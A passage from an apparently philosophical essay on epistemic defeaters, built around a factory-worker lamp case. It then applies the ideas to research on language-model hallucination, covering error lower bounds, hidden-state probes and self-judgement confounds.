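2. The lamp is on, and somebody has put up a notice about it, but the worker hasn't read it.
3. The lamp is off, but the superintendent tells him that it is on.
4. The lamp is off today. He knows that it is on one day in ten, but he can't tell which days.

### A lamp that nobody could know about

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides defeaters by whether they lie within the subject's perspective. Propositional defeaters lie outside it and prevent a justified true belief from being knowledge. Mental state defeaters, such as experiences and beliefs, lie within it and reduce or cancel the subject's justification. On this division, the worker in the first case is justified in believing that the widget is red but doesn't know it, because the lamp is outside his perspective.

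Goldman argued in 1976 that a person knows something only if he can distinguish the actual situation from any relevant alternative in which his belief would be false. In his example, Henry sees a barn in ordinary countryside. A papier-mâché barn isn't a relevant alternative there, so Henry knows that he is looking at a barn even though a good fake would fool him. In a district full of fakes the alternative is relevant, so he doesn't know, although the barn, his eyesight and his experience are all the same. Likewise, while the lamp is on, a white widget under the beam is a relevant alternative, and the worker can't distinguish it from the red one in front of him, so on Goldman's account he doesn't know that the widget is red.

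The worker is worse off than Henry, because the beam falls on the widget he is judging, while the fake barns stand elsewhere. Someone could think that Henry knows, because nothing is wrong with his view of the real barn, and still deny that the worker knows. Goldman's condition also needs an account of relevance, because it is unclear how many fakes there must be, or how near, before Henry loses his knowledge.

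Other philosophers say the worker loses knowledge because there is a fact that would destroy his justification if he learned it. This rule counts too many facts against knowledge. Suppose the lamp is off, and the superintendent falsely tells a visitor behind a closed door that it is on. The worker would have reason to distrust his eyes if he learned of the remark, but a remark he never hears doesn't seem to stop him from knowing the widget's colour. Graham and Lyons, in *The Structure of Defeat*, reject this analysis of knowledge, so they don't count unknown facts as defeaters. They could still use Goldman's condition to deny that the worker knows, because it doesn't involve defeaters.

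John Pollock's classic account of defeat explains why the worker is still justified. The account is evidentialist: justification depends on the evidence a person has. Let $M$ be a mental state that gives him a reason to believe $p$, such as the widget's looking red to him. Another state $M^*$ is a defeater if he could be in both states at once and the two together would not be a reason to believe $p$. It is an undercutting defeater if it is also a reason to doubt that he would be in $M$ only if $p$ were true. $M^*$ can be an experience, a memory or a belief, but it has to be in his mind, so the lamp does not defeat his justification.

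Most of Pollock's rivals can agree that the worker is justified. Philosophers who fault people for missing evidence can't fault him, since there was nothing he could have found. A reliabilist who judges eyesight by its record in normal light will also call him justified. Williamson is an exception, since he holds that if the lamp deprives the worker of knowledge, the worker has at best an excuse.

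### The unread notice

Pollock reaches the same verdict on the second case. Reading the notice would give the worker a defeater, but an unread notice isn't one of his mental states. The verdict seems too lenient if checking the notices is part of his job.

In *Defeat*, Simion describes two men who fail to register evidence against their beliefs. Bill is a sexist scientist who stops listening whenever a woman talks about science. When his colleague Mary, an expert, presents conclusive evidence that his experiment was flawed, he takes in none of it and goes on believing his result. Dr Jones is near retirement and hasn't kept up with his field, so he still thinks that stress causes stomach ulcers, although it is now common knowledge that bacteria do. Simion holds that neither man's belief is justified. She calls a defeater internal if it is in the person's mind, and external if he should have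 registered it but didn't.

Philosophers also speak of "normative defeaters", a term that Graham and Lyons point out has two uses. Sanford Goldberg and others use it for evidence that a person lacks but ought to have. In this sense, the notice defeats the worker's belief if he was supposed to read it, but not if it hangs in an office he has no reason to enter. Jennifer Lackey uses it for something a person ought to believe because of evidence he already has. In her example, an otherwise reliable optometrist wrongly tells Alice that her eyesight is almost useless. Alice rejects this for no good reason, then sees a car accident and believes what she saw. The worker would be in Alice's position if he had read the notice and dismissed it without good reason.

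Simion holds that defeaters are facts that a person is in a position to know and that make his belief less probable on his evidence. A worker who walks past the notice every morning is in a position to know that the lamp is on, so his belief loses justification. In the first case, the worker was not in a position to know this, so his belief did not lose justification.

Graham and Lyons reject external defeaters of this sort. On their reliabilist account, a defeater must come from a process that works only on states the person is already in. Otherwise, they say, owning an unopened encyclopedia would give someone justification to believe everything in it. Simion objects that this account leaves Bill justified, which she considers plainly wrong. Graham and Lyons could answer that Bill and Jones are bad inquirers whose beliefs still fit what they have to go on. That answer would judge a person's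 conduct separately from his belief, as Littlejohn did for Bertrand, though here the conduct is at fault.

The answer is fairly convincing for a worker who has merely missed a notice. It is less convincing for Bill, because it would let people keep their beliefs justified by covering their ears. Still, external defeaters need a limit too, since everyone is surrounded by unread books that contain evidence against something they believe. One limit is to count only the evidence a person has a duty to look for, but then justification can differ between two workers with the same experiences. If only one has the job of checking the notices, only the other is justified in believing that the widget is red.

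Graham and Lyons do accept some defeaters that a person hasn't noticed. Their character Chuck believes that he has never owned a weapon, having forgotten the throwing stars his parents gave him in the 1980s. If he could remember them after three seconds' thought, his justification is much weaker than it would otherwise be. If remembering them would take long concentration and watching some ninja films, it is only slightly weaker. So if the worker read the notice last month and forgot it, how much the notice counts against his belief depends on how easily he could remember it.

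### The false warning

In the third case, the light is good and the widget is red, but the superintendent, who is usually reliable, says that the lamp is on. On Pollock's account, this testimony is an undercutting defeater even though it is false, because it gives the worker a reason to doubt that the widget would look red only if it were red. The worker therefore loses his justification in this case, although he keeps it when the lamp is on without his knowledge. An evidentialist would expect this result, because evidentialists hold that justification depends on the worker's evidence rather than on the actual lighting.

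Suppose he refuses to believe the superintendent. Lackey would say that he has lost his justification anyway, because he ought to believe that the lamp is on, and that belief would conflict with trusting his eyes. Graham and Lyons think there is no need to appeal to this duty, since the testimony already weakens his total evidence. They also show that the appeal gives the wrong result when witnesses disagree. Edwina calls David from outside to say that it is raining, and then Fiona calls to say that it isn't. He has no reason to trust one over the other. Fiona's call defeats his belief that it is raining, but he has no duty to believe her, or even permission to, because he should have no opinion about whether it is raining.

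Reliabilists need a different explanation, because many of them think perception can justify a belief without giving the person any reason for it. In 1979 Goldman proposed that a belief loses its justification if the person has another reliable process available and would not have held the belief if he had used it. Listening to the superintendent is such a process.

Bob Beddor published two counterexamples in 2015. In one, Clarence believes that a university department will have a job opening. The head of department, Victor, tells him that the search is off, but Clarence hates Victor so much that nothing Victor says could convince him. No available process would have changed his mind, yet his belief is no longer justified. In the other, Harry sees a tree and believes it is there. He is very good at predicting what the sceptic Peter Unger would have advised in 1975, and he suspends judgment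 whenever he thinks of that advice. If he had used this reliable skill, he would have given up his belief about the tree, but merely having the skill doesn't make the belief less justified.

Graham and Lyons accept that Goldman's proposal fails, and they trace the failure to its reliance on what a person would believe rather than what he would be justified in believing. On their account, he has a warrant for $p$ if a good cognitive process available to him would be likely to produce $p$ from states he is already in, whether or not he would accept the result. He has a defeater if he has a warrant for not-$p$, or for the claim that his warrants for $p$ are inadequate. A worker who hates his superintendent therefore has a defeater that he ignores, whereas Harry has a warrant only for a belief about Unger's advice.

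Beddor's own remedy is to treat the inputs of reliable processes as reasons and then adopt Pollock's account. Simion objects that an implant could make a person believe a random encyclopedia entry whenever she sees a cow. Nearly all the entries are true, so the process is reliable, and on Beddor's definition seeing a cow is a reason to believe any of them. The implant seems to be a problem for Graham and Lyons too, unless their requirements for a good process exclude it.

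### A doubt with no basis

Suppose nobody has warned the worker, but a brain tumour convinces him that the lamp is on. Lackey holds that even an unjustified belief like this is a defeater, because it makes the worker's beliefs incoherent: he thinks both that the widget is red and that its red look is no sign of its colour. Tiozzo, in *A Defense of Doxastic Defeaters*, also defends defeaters of this kind, although he grants that they seem to conflict with evidentialism.

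Graham and Lyons reply that coherence requires the worker to give up one of the beliefs, but not specifically the well-supported one, so he can restore coherence by dropping the doubt. They think the opposite view seems plausible because sentences such as "given that he thinks the lamp is on, he shouldn't trust his eyes" are ambiguous. This may mean that he shouldn't combine the two attitudes, which is true, or that once he has the doubt, he should stop trusting his eyes, which is the point in dispute. Someone who irrationally believes that a tank of piranhas is a hologram would be consistent if he put his hand in it, but he would still have no good reason to do so.

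Simion distinguishes losing a belief from losing the justification for it. A bias against women may stop a man from believing what a woman tells him, but it doesn't remove the justification her testimony provides.

I think these arguments show that the worker still has propositional justification, meaning good reason to believe that the widget is red. But the doubt may damage his doxastic justification, because someone who is convinced that his eyes are useless and trusts them anyway doesn't seem to be responding properly to his reasons.

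### Evidence against one's own reasoning

A warning can also be about the person rather than the light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* defines higher-order evidence as evidence that bears on a believer's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation. Lasonen-Aarnio's *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* (2013) describes a climber in the Himalayas who has to abseil down a long pitch. He has checked several times that his anchor is sound, that he hasn't underestimated the length of the pitch, and that the rope is threaded correctly. He then gets evidence that he is in serious danger of mild hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while making it seem fine. Suppose his reasoning was in fact faultless.

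This evidence differs from ordinary undercutting evidence because the climber learns from it that his belief may never have been justified. If the worker learns that the lamp is on, he can still say that he was justified in trusting his eyes until then.

González de Prado's *Dispossessing Defeat* illustrates another difference. Jane calculates that she owes her friend Olga 55 dollars. She then learns that she has taken a pill that very probably makes her arithmetic unreliable without her being able to notice. The pill has in fact had no effect. The fact that she took it isn't evidence that she owes a different amount, so it doesn't rebut her conclusion. It also doesn't weaken the support for her conclusion in the way the lamp weakens the support from an object's looking red, because her premises still entail the answer. Yet it seems she should suspend judgment.

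### How far such evidence can go

Lasonen-Aarnio argues that evidence of this kind can't defeat without limit. She starts from the common view that a belief is justified if it comes from following correct rules. Applied to Jane, the argument runs as follows:

1. A correct rule requires people to believe what follows from premises they know, at least when they have worked it out. So it requires Jane to believe that she owes 55 dollars.
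2. The news about the pill changes neither the premises nor what follows from them, so the rule still requires her to believe it.
3. If evidence of faulty reasoning always defeats, then another correct rule requires her to give up the belief.
4. Correct rules therefore require her both to believe it and not to believe it.

One could add an exception to the first rule for people who have evidence that they are reasoning badly. But someone can also have evidence that she has misapplied the amended rule, so it will need a further exception, and so on. A defender of defeat might then suppose that a single rule, which Lasonen-Aarnio calls an Über-rule, gives the right response for every situation. She doubts that anyone could state such a rule in a finite and informative way, so it couldn't guide anyone. She also imagines a trustworthy oracle who tells a person that the Über-rule's recommendation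 for her situation is wrong. This testimony seems to defeat whatever the rule recommends.

Another option is to rank the rules so that the cautious one prevails. But the ranking is itself a kind of rule, and a person can have evidence against it. Either it ultimately rests on an Über-rule, or each ranking needs another above it, without end. A third option is to accept that Jane faces a real dilemma, but then it is hard to explain why suspending judgment is the better choice.

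Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be rational even when a person has strong evidence that it isn't. A climber who ignores the danger of hypoxia still deserves criticism, because he shows a disposition that is bad for acquiring knowledge. She calls such a person unreasonable but thinks his belief may be justified.

Conee (2021), in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, defends defeat by denying that a theory of justification has to guide anybody. Such a theory can be true even if it is too complicated to follow, just as a theory of what knowledge is need not help anybody acquire it. He also rejects the oracle argument, because a trustworthy oracle's testimony that a person isn't justified in believing something can remove the justification. The correct theory then no longer implies that the person is justified, so the oracle's testimony doesn't contradict it.

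A harder case for Conee is evidence that every attitude a person might take, including suspending judgment, is almost certain to be unjustified. He answers that evidence that counts equally against every attitude, with no explanation of why, is too indiscriminate to change anything, so someone who has heard a good forecast of rain may go on expecting rain. If the evidence counts especially against believing, that person should suspend judgment. Nothing can defeat the justification for suspending judgment, because it requires only the lack of a good enough reason to believe or disbelieve.

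So a person can be justified in suspending judgment and also in believing that he isn't justified in doing so. Conee accepts this result, which is Lasonen-Aarnio's conclusion restricted to suspension. His main reply depends on distinguishing what makes a belief justified from what a person can follow. This reply protects the theory but gives the climber no procedure for deciding how much to trust his own checks.

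González de Prado tries to avoid the conflict between the rules. He holds that people ought to have the attitudes supported by the reasons they possess, and that a person possesses a reason only if she can rely on it competently. After learning about the pill, Jane can no longer rely competently on her premises as reasons for her answer. Those reasons are as strong as before, but she no longer possesses them, and the reasons she still has favour suspending judgment. By suspending judgment, she therefore responds properly to all the reasons she has.

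The pill did nothing, so Jane's arithmetic is as good as ever. If competence requires only a working skill, she still possesses her reasons, and her caution deprives her of a correct belief. González de Prado's proposal therefore works only if competence also depends on whether she has good reason to doubt her skill.

### Knowing that one could not notice

In the fourth case, the worker knows that the lamp is on one day in ten and that he can't tell which days. Today it is off. What he knows about the lamp can defeat his belief even on accounts where the hidden lamp alone did not.

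On Pollock's account, the worker's belief about the lamp's schedule is a mental state that gives him some reason to doubt that the widget would look red only if it were red. Pollock's early definition makes defeat all or nothing, but Graham and Lyons restate it so that a defeater can reduce justification without removing it. On their own account, the worker can reason from what he already believes to the conclusion that his eyes are less reliable here than elsewhere. On Simion's account, the schedule is a fact that he knows and that lowers the probability that the widget is red. On all of these accounts, the worker has a defeater even if the lamp is off. Similarly, Henry loses his knowledge at most while he is unaware of the fake barns. If someone tells him that most barns in the district are fake, he also loses his justification, even if he is looking at a real one.

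The worker's belief is defeated only if he knows both that the lamp is sometimes on and that he couldn't notice it. If it buzzed when it was on, he could take the silence to show that it was off, and the schedule wouldn't matter. If he knew only that he couldn't notice a hidden lamp, and had no reason to think there was one, he would be in the same position as everyone is with Descartes' demon. If that were enough to defeat his belief, nobody would be justified in believing anything about the world.

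It is less clear how high the error rate must be. Lasonen-Aarnio describes two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic, who get 457 and 459 for the same problem. Each might be only 50 per cent confident that he made the mistake, which wouldn't justify him in believing that he did. Yet many philosophers think the disagreement defeats each friend's justification for his answer. An error rate of one day in ten is a weaker reason for doubt. The worker might still be justified in stating the widget's colour in casual conversation, but not in a job that requires near certainty.

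Opponents can object that if any known error rate counts against a belief, no ordinary belief is ever fully justified, because everyone knows that eyesight and memory sometimes fail. A defender can accept this, since a small error rate will usually weaken a belief's justification only slightly.

Pritchard restricts his theory of factive reasons to people who have no reason to doubt the conditions, and the worker has one. So the theory doesn't support the claim that on a good day the worker sees that the widget is red, and that this reason rules out its being white, whatever happens on other days. Williamson could count the widget's colour as evidence if the worker knows it, but Goldman's barn case raises the question of whether the worker does know it, given how often the lamp is on.

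Lasonen-Aarnio's objection goes further, because she thinks her puzzle casts doubt on the usual view of defeat in general. Her objection applies most directly when the error rate concerns reasoning. Suppose the worker adds up the day's output, knowing that on one day in ten fumes impair his arithmetic without his noticing. Today there are no fumes, and his figures entail the total. On the view Conee defends, the error rate can reduce his justification for believing the total. González de Prado allows that access to a reason can become precarious as well as blocked, so he could say that the error rate makes the worker's access to his figures less secure. Lasonen-Aarnio can say that the belief is still justified but that the worker is unreasonable if he ignores the risk of fumes. On her view, the criticism applies to the habit of ignoring that risk, which will sooner or later give him a wrong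 total, and not to today's belief.

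## Measuring whether the system can tell its correct answers from its errors

The factory worker knew how often the lamp was on and that he couldn't notice it. Someone who relies on a language model usually doesn't know how often it is wrong, or whether anything inside it differs when it is. Statistical theory bears on the first question, and experiments on hidden states bear on the second. Researchers in both fields call a model's plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

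### A lower bound on errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a model's errors from a failure to sort true statements from false ones. The paper divides a finite set of plausible statements into valid ones ($V$) and errors ($E$). In its Is-It-Valid task, a classifier must label one statement at a time as valid or not. Half the statements come from the training texts, which the paper assumes are free of errors, and the other half are picked uniformly at random from $E$.

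Any language model can act as a classifier for this task, because it gives every statement $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$. The rule is to label $x$ valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and to label it an error otherwise. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the share of statements that this rule mislabels, and let $\mathrm{err}$ be the probability that the model itself produces an error. Then

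$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration in a weaker sense than the calibration of stated confidence. Let $A$ be the set of statements above the threshold. Then $\delta$ is the difference between $p(A)$, the share of training statements in $A$, and $\hat p(A)$, the share of the model's outputs in $A$.

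The proof takes a few lines. Let $B$ be the set of statements at or below the threshold. The classifier goes wrong by accepting errors in $A$ and by rejecting valid statements in $B$. Each half of the test has a weight of one half, so

$$2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} = \frac{|A \cap E|}{|E|} + p(B)$$

1. Every error in $A$ has a probability above $1/|E|$ under the model. The model therefore produces errors from $A$ with a total probability of at least $|A \cap E|/|E|$.
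2. The model gives $B$ a total probability of at least $p(B) - \delta$, because the two shares differ by the same amount outside $A$ as inside it.
3. Part of this probability goes to valid statements. There are at most $|V|$ of them in $B$, each with a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so they take up no more than $|V|/|E|$. The remainder, at least $p(B) - \delta - |V|/|E|$, goes to errors.
4. Adding the errors from $A$ and from $B$ gives the bound.

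The bound matters only if $\delta$ is small. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect this after pretraining, when a model learns to predict a large body of text. Pretraining minimises a loss, the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over the training texts. Suppose we multiplied all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor, then rescaled the total to 1. The slope of the loss under this change has magnitude $\delta$. If $\delta$ were large, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, so training should already have made that change.

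### Birthdays

Birthdays show what the bound implies for facts that follow no pattern. If a person's birthday never appears in the training texts, a model has no way to distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. A classifier will then mislabel half the test statements about that person on average. The bound is twice that error rate, which is 1, so a model that names a date will almost certainly name a wrong one.

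Predicting the error rate requires knowing how often questions concern such people. Alan Turing found that the chance that the next item in a sample will be new is roughly the share of items that have occurred exactly once so far. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training texts appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. These needn't be the birthdays that appear once, since the model can memorise those, but their number indicates how many others are missing from the training texts.

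The full theorem subtracts some small terms. With $N$ training examples and a share $s$ of them appearing once, the error rate is, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, no lower than

$$s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

For $s = 0.20$, a hundred million examples and $\delta = 0$, this comes to $0.20 - 0.005 - 0.015$, or about 18 per cent. A model that learns well can't do much worse than the bound. One that memorises every birthday in its training data and guesses evenly among the dates for everyone else has an error rate close to $s$.

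Errors can come from a model's design as well as from missing facts. A trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two, can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". If it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", and both beginnings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

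### What the bound leaves out

A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to all others makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues use this example against the claim that hallucination is inevitable. The program is consistent with the theorem because its outputs don't resemble the training texts and $\delta$ is large. Further training can likewise teach a chatbot to abstain, although Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading rules discourage abstaining.

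The classifier in the theorem's proof is an outside observer that reads the model's probabilities and compares them with a threshold. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the model itself could use those probabilities to report that it is unsure.

The classifier is also tested on errors picked at random, whereas a user needs to detect the errors that the model actually makes. Suppose there are 1,000 cities in which Obama might have been born, and a model gives Chicago a probability of 0.60, Honolulu 0.39, and the other 998 cities 0.01 between them. The threshold for accepting a city is 1/999, so the classifier rightly accepts Honolulu, rightly rejects 998 wrong cities and wrongly accepts Chicago. Its misclassification rate is about 0.0005. The theorem's lower bound on the model's error rate is twice that rate minus the ratio $|V|/|E|$ of 1/999, which is zero. Yet the model names a wrong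 city 61 per cent of the time. The bound explains well why a model invents birthdays for people it has never read about, but it can be zero even when a strong, misleading association causes frequent errors.

### When detection is possible in principle

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends a 2024 result by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, two of its authors. *Innovation* (2026) separates two claims in that result. The first is that a calibrated model must sometimes err, and the second is that its error rate roughly equals the probability of meeting a fact missing from its training. The paper strengthens the first claim and proves new lower bounds on the error rate.

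*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the correct statements as an unknown "language" from a given collection of candidates. A detector sees more and more correct statements and must eventually settle whether a model's outputs stay inside that language. The paper proves that this is as hard as identifying the language, which is impossible for many collections. It is hard because the detector can't tell whether a statement it hasn't yet seen is false or is a correct one that will appear later. If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, detection is always possible in the limit.

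Producing only correct statements can be easier than detecting errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) builds on a 2024 proof that, for any countable collection of languages, an algorithm can learn from correct examples alone to produce only correct new statements after some finite time. A system may therefore stop making errors even when no detector could confirm that it has. Kalai and colleagues claim that producing valid statements is harder than recognising them, but they assume different conditions. Their classifier learns from labelled errors, and their model has to match the whole range of its training texts, while the algorithm in the 2024 proof may keep to a narrow part of the language. Panigrahi and colleagues study algorithms that keep making errors indefinitely at a limited rate. For every rate above zero, they find a collection that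 an algorithm can handle at that rate but at no lower one.

These results concern unlimited data and give no figures for real systems, but they suggest that a detector should learn from labelled errors as well as correct answers, as probes of hidden states do.

### Sorting errors by what produced them

Cheang and colleagues tested whether such probes work equally well on errors with different causes. They took 12,293 facts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates from the public database Wikidata and turned each into an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". Two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, completed the sentences by greedy decoding.

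To sort the wrong answers, the researchers blocked attention from the name, which normally carries information about the person to the end of the prompt, and measured how far the probabilities for the next token changed. If $P$ is the distribution before blocking, $Q$ the distribution afterwards and $M$ the average of the two, their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac12 \sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

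The divergence is zero if blocking changes nothing. With only two possible answers, it is 0.37 if blocking cuts the probability of one from 0.9 to 0.1, but only 0.002 if the probability falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The researchers set the dividing line at the average divergence for correct answers. Wrong answers above the line count as recall-driven errors, because they depended heavily on what the model associates with the name, and those below it count as unanchored errors.

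LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 recall-driven errors and 7,381 unanchored errors. Mistral's figures were similar, at 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655. Recall-driven errors made up about 16 per cent of LLaMA's errors, but the share depended on how well known the people were. For the least-known people, measured by Wikipedia page views, 94 per cent of LLaMA's answers were unanchored errors and 1 per cent were recall-driven errors. For the best known, the figures were 34 and 14 per cent respectively, so nearly three in ten errors were recall-driven. Users probably ask more often about famous people, which would make recall-driven errors more common in practice than in the test set.

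### What the hidden states revealed

The hidden states behind recall-driven errors closely resemble those behind correct answers on several measures. In LLaMA, the vectors for the person's name had about the same length in both groups, while those behind unanchored errors were about 5 per cent shorter in the middle layers. The states at the last token of the prompt differed more. In the early layers they were all alike, with an average similarity of about 0.9 within each group. By layer 25 the similarity had dropped to about 0.2 for both correct answers and recall-driven errors, because information about each person had made the states less alike. It was still about 0.5 for unanchored errors, because those states contained little information about the person and mostly reflected the wording of the prompt.

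The silhouette coefficient is a standard measure of how well two groups form separate clusters, and a value near zero means that the groups overlap. Compared with correct answers, unanchored errors had a coefficient of 0.40 and recall-driven errors had one of 0.002.

The researchers picked out recall-driven errors for depending on the name as correct answers do. They accept that the sorting therefore guarantees this result for the flow of attention. But they also corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token, which the sorting didn't use. This strongly affected both correct answers and recall-driven errors, and affected unanchored errors much less.

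To see whether the errors were detectable, the researchers trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested them on 200 new answers of each sort. They also tried simpler signals that need no access to hidden states. In another test, they sampled five answers to each prompt and scored how well the answers agreed. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

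| Signal | Recall-driven errors | Unanchored errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Mistral showed the same gap. Its last-token probe scored 0.92 on unanchored errors and 0.63 on recall-driven ones, and the probability of the answer scored 0.89 and 0.46, respectively.

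The signals in the table detect unanchored errors well but are close to useless for recall-driven ones. When a model has little information about a person, it spreads its probability over many names, and its hidden state reflects this. When it has a strong association, it concentrates its probability on a few names, whether or not the association is correct. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. The 0.69 for recall-driven errors is clearly better than chance (95 per cent confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), so hidden states carry some trace of these errors, but it is too weak to rely on.

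The researchers then trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that it had answered with unanchored errors and to keep its correct answers to 1,000 others. It then refused 82 per cent of new questions that had led to unanchored errors, but only 28 per cent of those that had led to recall-driven errors. It also refused 29.5 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it had hardly learned to treat recall-driven errors differently from correct answers. When trained on recall-driven errors instead, it still refused only 33 per cent of the questions that had led to them.

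For these models, a correct answer and a recall-driven error are therefore close to being a good case and a bad case, though they are less alike than Gary and Barry, who are duplicates. The hidden states for two different questions are never identical, and a better probe might find a difference that these probes missed.

Both models are also small by present standards, and the results may not hold for larger ones or for those that reason at length before they answer. All the prompts were short sentences with one fact missing, and the researchers didn't ask the models how confident they were.

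The dividing line is also somewhat arbitrary. It is an average over correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it, and these would have counted as unanchored if they had been wrong. The researchers didn't remove them, so the correct answers may include lucky guesses. A different line would change the counts and might narrow the gap between the table's two columns.

### Answers that a model holds but does not give

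Other experiments suggest that models have more information than their answers show. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Muru Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on questions that were hard to answer in one step, such as whether a large number is prime. The models often began with a wrong yes or no and then supported it with a false claim, such as an invented factorisation. When shown these claims in a separate conversation, ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of them as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87 per cent.

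Those models are now old, and current ones usually work through such a question before answering. In a later example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. Spelling out the word helps because it uses a different computation from the one that went wrong. Asking a model again where Obama was born may only trigger the same association, which would explain why agreement between five answers was such a poor indicator of recall-driven errors.

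Information about the right answer can also be present while the model is producing the wrong one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions each. They looked at the first token of the answer. A model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and greedy decoding picks the highest. If $a$ is the right token and $b$ its strongest rival, the selection margin is

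$$M = z_a - z_b$$

where $z$ is the score. The model fails when the margin is negative. The researchers asked how often, in these failures, a probe could still decode the right token from the middle layers. The probe had to rank it above up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same type.

The probe decoded the right answer in 27 to 31 per cent of the failures, depending on the model. A control probe, trained in the same way but with random answers in place of the right ones, succeeded in 10 to 15 per cent, so the training procedure accounts for part of the result. Two other decoding methods succeeded in 23 to 43 per cent. However, the three methods often picked out different failures, and all three agreed on only 10 to 16 per cent. Ruscio and Thompson therefore avoid saying that the model "knew" the answer, and claim only that a particular method could decode it.

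They also raised the support for the right token at the last step to the level typical of the model's successes. This made the right token win in 83 to 92 per cent of failures, while a random change of the same size almost never did. But the model then completed the whole answer correctly in only 30 to 38 per cent of cases. The failures with a decodable answer were no easier to repair than the others. An engineer has to know the right answer to make this change, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have corrected itself.

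The wording of the prompt also mattered, as the model answered some questions correctly in one format but not in another. When the researchers copied the hidden state from the successful version into the later layers of the failing one, the model ranked the correct first token highest in 56 to 89 per cent of cases. Copying the hidden state from a different question had this effect in at most 12 per cent.

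These findings are compatible with those of Cheang and colleagues. The probe had to rank the right answer above a handful of decoys, not above the wrong answer the model gave. A hidden state might support Honolulu more than most cities, but Chicago even more. An observer could then decode Honolulu without finding any sign that Chicago was wrong. Ruscio and Thompson didn't sort their failures by cause, so we don't know how many were recall-driven.

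### Reading the model's own opinion by mistake

A probe with a good score may be detecting something other than correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) points out that a model asked to judge its own answers usually accepts the correct ones and rejects the wrong ones. A probe trained to separate correct answers from wrong ones could therefore be detecting the model's judgement, and an ordinary test wouldn't reveal this.

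Lu looked for cases in which the two come apart. He used four models with up to 14 billion parameters, and two kinds of question, mathematical problems and questions about film actors. For each question, a model produced eight answers, and Lu kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. He took one of each and asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. He kept only the pairs in which the model gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for each answer. This produced four groups:

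- right answers that the model accepts ($A$)
- right answers that it rejects ($B$)
- wrong answers that it accepts ($C$)
- wrong answers that it rejects ($D$)

Groups $B$ and $C$ are the informative ones because a probe that reads correctness should score $B$ above $C$, while one that reads the model's opinion should score $C$ above $B$. Lu recorded the hidden states at the end of each answer, before the model received the question about its belief.

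He built a probe by subtracting the model's average state for wrong answers from its average state for right ones, without using the model's verdicts on them. He then tested the probe built on mathematics questions on answers about films, and vice versa. In all eight tests, the probe tended to score wrong answers the model had accepted above right answers it had rejected. It did so for 57 to 87 per cent of such pairs, depending on the test.

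Lu also tried to separate the two influences. Writing $\mu$ for the average state of a group, he defined one direction for the model's opinion and one for correctness:

$$W_{\text{opinion}} = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\big], \qquad W_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\big]$$

The two add up to $\mu_A - \mu_D$, the difference between right answers the model accepts and wrong ones it rejects. A probe trained only on such clear cases would mix both influences. On the conflicting groups from the other kind of question, the opinion direction predicted the model's opinion with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.93, but the correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.17 and 0.44, worse than guessing. The gap remained after Lu controlled for the length and probability of the answers.

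He deliberately selected conflicts in which the model was fairly confident, so his figures don't show how common such conflicts are. His probes were also differences between averages, and a more flexible probe trained for one subject might do better. But the results show that a probe can predict correctness in ordinary tests and fail where an independent check is most valuable. If the model reports confidence in its answer and the probe agrees, that agreement may not be independent evidence that the answer is correct.

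Lu suggests that a model's opinion of its answer may draw on familiarity or fluency. If so, a strong association could both produce a wrong answer and lead the model to accept it. Neither study tested this directly, because Lu didn't sort errors by cause and Cheang and colleagues didn't ask the models for their opinions.

### Reporting each kind of error separately

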